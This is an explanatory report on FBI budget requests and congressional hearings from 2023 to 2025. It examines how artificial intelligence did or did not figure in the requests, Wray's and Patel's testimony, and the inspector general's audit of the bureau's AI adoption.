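Rev's transcript of the April 2023 House hearing, *FBI Director Wray Appears Before House Committee to Discuss Agency Budget Transcript* (2023), quotes the subcommittee's chair, Hal Rogers, as giving the 2024 cyber increase as "6.3 million". That figure is wrong, because Rogers called the cyber increase the largest, ahead of $53 million for DNA work, and Wray put it at a little over $63 million.

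Most of the 2025 increase was to restore positions the FBI had lost, and some of those may have been in cyber work. The fall in the cyber request to $7.0 million therefore does not mean the bureau had become less worried about hacking.

The FBI's requests for child protection do not match Wray's testimony about AI. In May 2023 he asked for 17 more positions for crimes against children and human trafficking without mentioning AI. In April 2024 he warned that AI had made sextortion easier, but that year's request had no separate increase for such crimes. Some of the 270 restored positions may have gone to them, though the FBI said only that the positions would support "critical national security and law enforcement cases and programs".

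The U.S. Government's 2025 budget included an AI item in its homeland security pages, headed "Deploys Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly", so a request for that year could include a named AI item.

### Where AI could fit into the requests

The most obvious way the requests could have helped the FBI deal with AI was by funding cyber staff. Investigators can trace stolen data or help a hospital recover from an attack whether or not the hacker used AI. Wray told the House in April 2023 that the cyber money would pay for training, faster exchange of information with companies, and specialized squads in more field offices. The smaller 2025 increase was mainly for helping victims and responding to attacks.

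Similarly, the additional counterintelligence staff could have investigated the theft of American AI, and specialists in crimes against children could have handled cases involving fake images. These uses are inferred from the kind of work each group does. The FBI's descriptions of the increases do not assign any of the money to AI.

Data analysis is another natural use for AI. The FBI said its intelligence technology included tools for social media analysis and "big data exploitation", but it requested no increase for information technology in its intelligence budget. That amount stayed at $176.8 million, compared with $291.7 million in 2023.

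Enhancements also show only what an agency wants to add. In April 2023, for example, Representative Robert Aderholt compared the $4.5 million increase for counterintelligence with $14.1 million for zero-emission vehicles. Wray replied that the FBI already had hundreds of millions of dollars in counterintelligence programs, and that Congress had added $34 million and 88 positions the year before. The FBI could likewise have been paying for AI out of its existing budget.

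### Questions about AI at the budget hearings

Nobody mentioned AI at the April 2023 House hearing. Members asked about fentanyl, Mexican cartels, Section 702 and the FBI's search of Donald Trump's home at Mar-a-Lago.

At the Senate hearing on June 4, 2024, Senator Chris Coons listed AI among the American technologies that China was trying to steal and asked how the additional money for 2025 would help, according to Rev's *FBI Director Christopher Wray Testifies on the 2025 Budget*. Wray said the FBI had about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese theft of information and technology. He repeated his 50-to-one comparison with China's hackers and urged Congress not to set the bureau back. He did not say how any of the new money would address the theft of AI in particular.

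Jeanne Shaheen, the subcommittee's chair, asked about a robocall that used a cloned voice of President Biden to target New Hampshire voters. Wray compared AI to early social media, which he called a "gigantic bullhorn" for foreign disinformation. As in January, he said AI strengthened an old threat, this time by making deception cheaper, faster and more sophisticated. He said AI did not change the FBI's legal powers.

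Wray said private companies would be the key to detecting AI at scale, because "AI is actually pretty good at detecting AI". The FBI's role was mainly to share information and act where it had authority, which may help explain why he did not ask for money to build detection tools. But relying on companies has a weakness, because detectors often do worse on material from generators they were not trained on.

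Shaheen then asked about sexually explicit fakes. Wray called AI "just one more tool" for extortionists and said the FBI would pursue child sexual abuse material whether or not AI had produced it. He ended by asking what would happen to the children the FBI rescues if Congress cut the budget again. This was the closest he came at the hearing to linking AI to the budget, but he was arguing for the whole program rather than anything specific to AI.

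No one at either hearing asked how the FBI itself used AI.

### What would a 22 percent cut have done?

The argument over money in April 2023 was about a much larger sum than any of the enhancements. The day before the House hearing, Republicans had narrowly passed a bill to cut federal spending. Matt Cartwright, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said it would cut non-defense programs by 22 percent and asked Wray how that would affect the FBI.

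Wray did not mention AI in his answer. He said hundreds more violent criminals and child predators would be at large, and scores of threats from China would go unaddressed. He also said the FBI would be less able to fight ransomware, and more hackers would get into its own systems, which were blocking about 15 million unauthorized connections a week.

These answers assumed that a 22 percent cut would reduce every kind of work by roughly 22 percent. That gives a sense of scale but is a poor forecast, since a director would normally try to protect the most important work. Wray had a reason not to say what he would give up first, since Congress might then have cut it.

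The 22 percent figure was also uncertain. Rogers had said that about 60 percent of the FBI's request for salaries and expenses counted as defense spending. If Congress had spared that part, a 22 percent cut to the rest would have reduced the total by about nine percent. Cartwright's estimate that the FBI would lose 11,000 positions, or a third of its workforce, implied a cut larger than 22 percent. The bill did not become law, but a compromise that June limited spending for the next two years.

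### A cut of $32 million or $500 million?

In June 2024 Wray told senators that the FBI's 2024 budget was almost $500 million below what it needed "just to sustain our 2023 efforts". Shaheen had just described the same budget as a cut of $32 million, or 0.3 percent. Both figures were right because Wray and Shaheen were using different baselines.

The $32 million Shaheen cited is how much less Congress provided for the FBI's salaries and expenses. The FBI's *Summary of Requirements* (2024) lists $10,676.0 million under the stopgap law that kept the bureau running at the previous year's rate. Congress eventually provided $10,643.7 million for 2024, $32.3 million less.

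Wray's figure was the gap between that final amount and the cost of continuing the same work, which had risen with pay and prices. Shaheen put the gap at $484 million, so the FBI would have needed about $11.13 billion to close it. Wray later called this "effectively a $500 million cut", which was fair only with the word "effectively", because funding in dollars was nearly flat, as Senator Jerry Moran pointed out.

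Wray said the shortfall left the FBI with about 1,000 positions it could not fill. The bureau's tables support this, since they list 37,000 positions for 2023 and 35,967 for 2024.

When Moran asked whether restoring 270 positions was the FBI's highest priority, Wray said it was. This probably explains the lack of an AI item in the 2025 request better than any lack of concern about the technology does, since an agency trying to restore positions had little room to ask for a new program.

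### What Congress provided

Congress did not give the FBI an overall increase in either year. For 2025 it passed another stopgap law, which covered the whole year. The FBI's *Summary of Requirements* for fiscal 2026 lists $10,643.7 million for salaries and expenses in both 2024 and 2025, about $629 million less than the FBI had requested for 2025. Including construction, the bureau's total for 2025 was $10.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation*.

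Because the total did not increase, the FBI could pay for the work in the table only by taking money from something else. The number of positions fell again, to 35,092.

### The FBI's own use of AI

The Justice Department's inspector general found that a shortage of money was slowing the FBI's adoption of AI. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published a month before Wray left office, concluded that the bureau was still in the early stages of adopting it. The audit covered AI for national security work, especially collecting and analyzing intelligence.

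The FBI had written an AI policy, set up an ethics council to approve uses of AI, and begun an inventory of those uses. But it had not finished working out what AI it needed, which would have made it hard to decide how much money to request.

Congress also settled the 2024 budget without an FBI report that could have prompted questions. A 2022 law required the bureau to report on its AI efforts by June 21, 2023, but it had not completed the report as of September 2024. The law contained fifteen provisions for the auditors to check. The FBI could not complete ten of them, including two on budgeting, until the Office of the Director of National Intelligence acted. The FBI had completed three of the other five.

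Besides money, the main obstacle was hiring and keeping technical staff. The department's chief AI officer considered this the FBI's biggest problem and blamed uncompetitive pay, FedScoop reported. Wray had told Moran in June 2024 that the FBI's powers to offer higher pay to cyber specialists were "not where they need to be", and worried that federal agencies would poach such people from one another. Better pay would probably have helped the FBI recruit AI specialists too.

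The auditors also found technical obstacles. The FBI needed to modernize its computer systems and how it organized data, and it could not always tell whether a commercial product contained AI. The ethics council could also delay the adoption of AI if changing rules left a backlog of proposed uses awaiting approval.

### Kash Patel's testimony

Wray's successor, Kash Patel, presented AI to appropriators as a tool the FBI needed. According to MeriTalk, he told a House hearing in May 2025 that no group of people could go through all the information the bureau receives. He wanted AI to sort it, discard what was not useful and bring the rest to FBI leaders' attention. He said the bureau was still working out where computers should take over and where people should.

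Rogers, who had not mentioned AI in April 2023, now called it a "double-edged sword" that could help the economy but endanger hospitals, banks and children. The White House had proposed cutting the FBI's budget by $545 million. Patel said the FBI needed about $11.1 billion, roughly $1 billion more than the White House proposed. MeriTalk's account gives no separate amount for AI. The next day Patel told senators that he supported the president's budget.

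The FBI's use of AI grew without a larger budget. The bureau doubled its AI applications in a year, according to *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, FEDagent's account of the Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory. The inventory counts AI uses rather than spending, and the department withheld some entries.

Much of this AI comes from outside companies. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* found that vendor-built products appeared to underlie all but one of the FBI's "high-impact" systems, a federal category for AI with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. The FBI can therefore acquire AI through ordinary software purchases, without asking Congress for a separate AI program.
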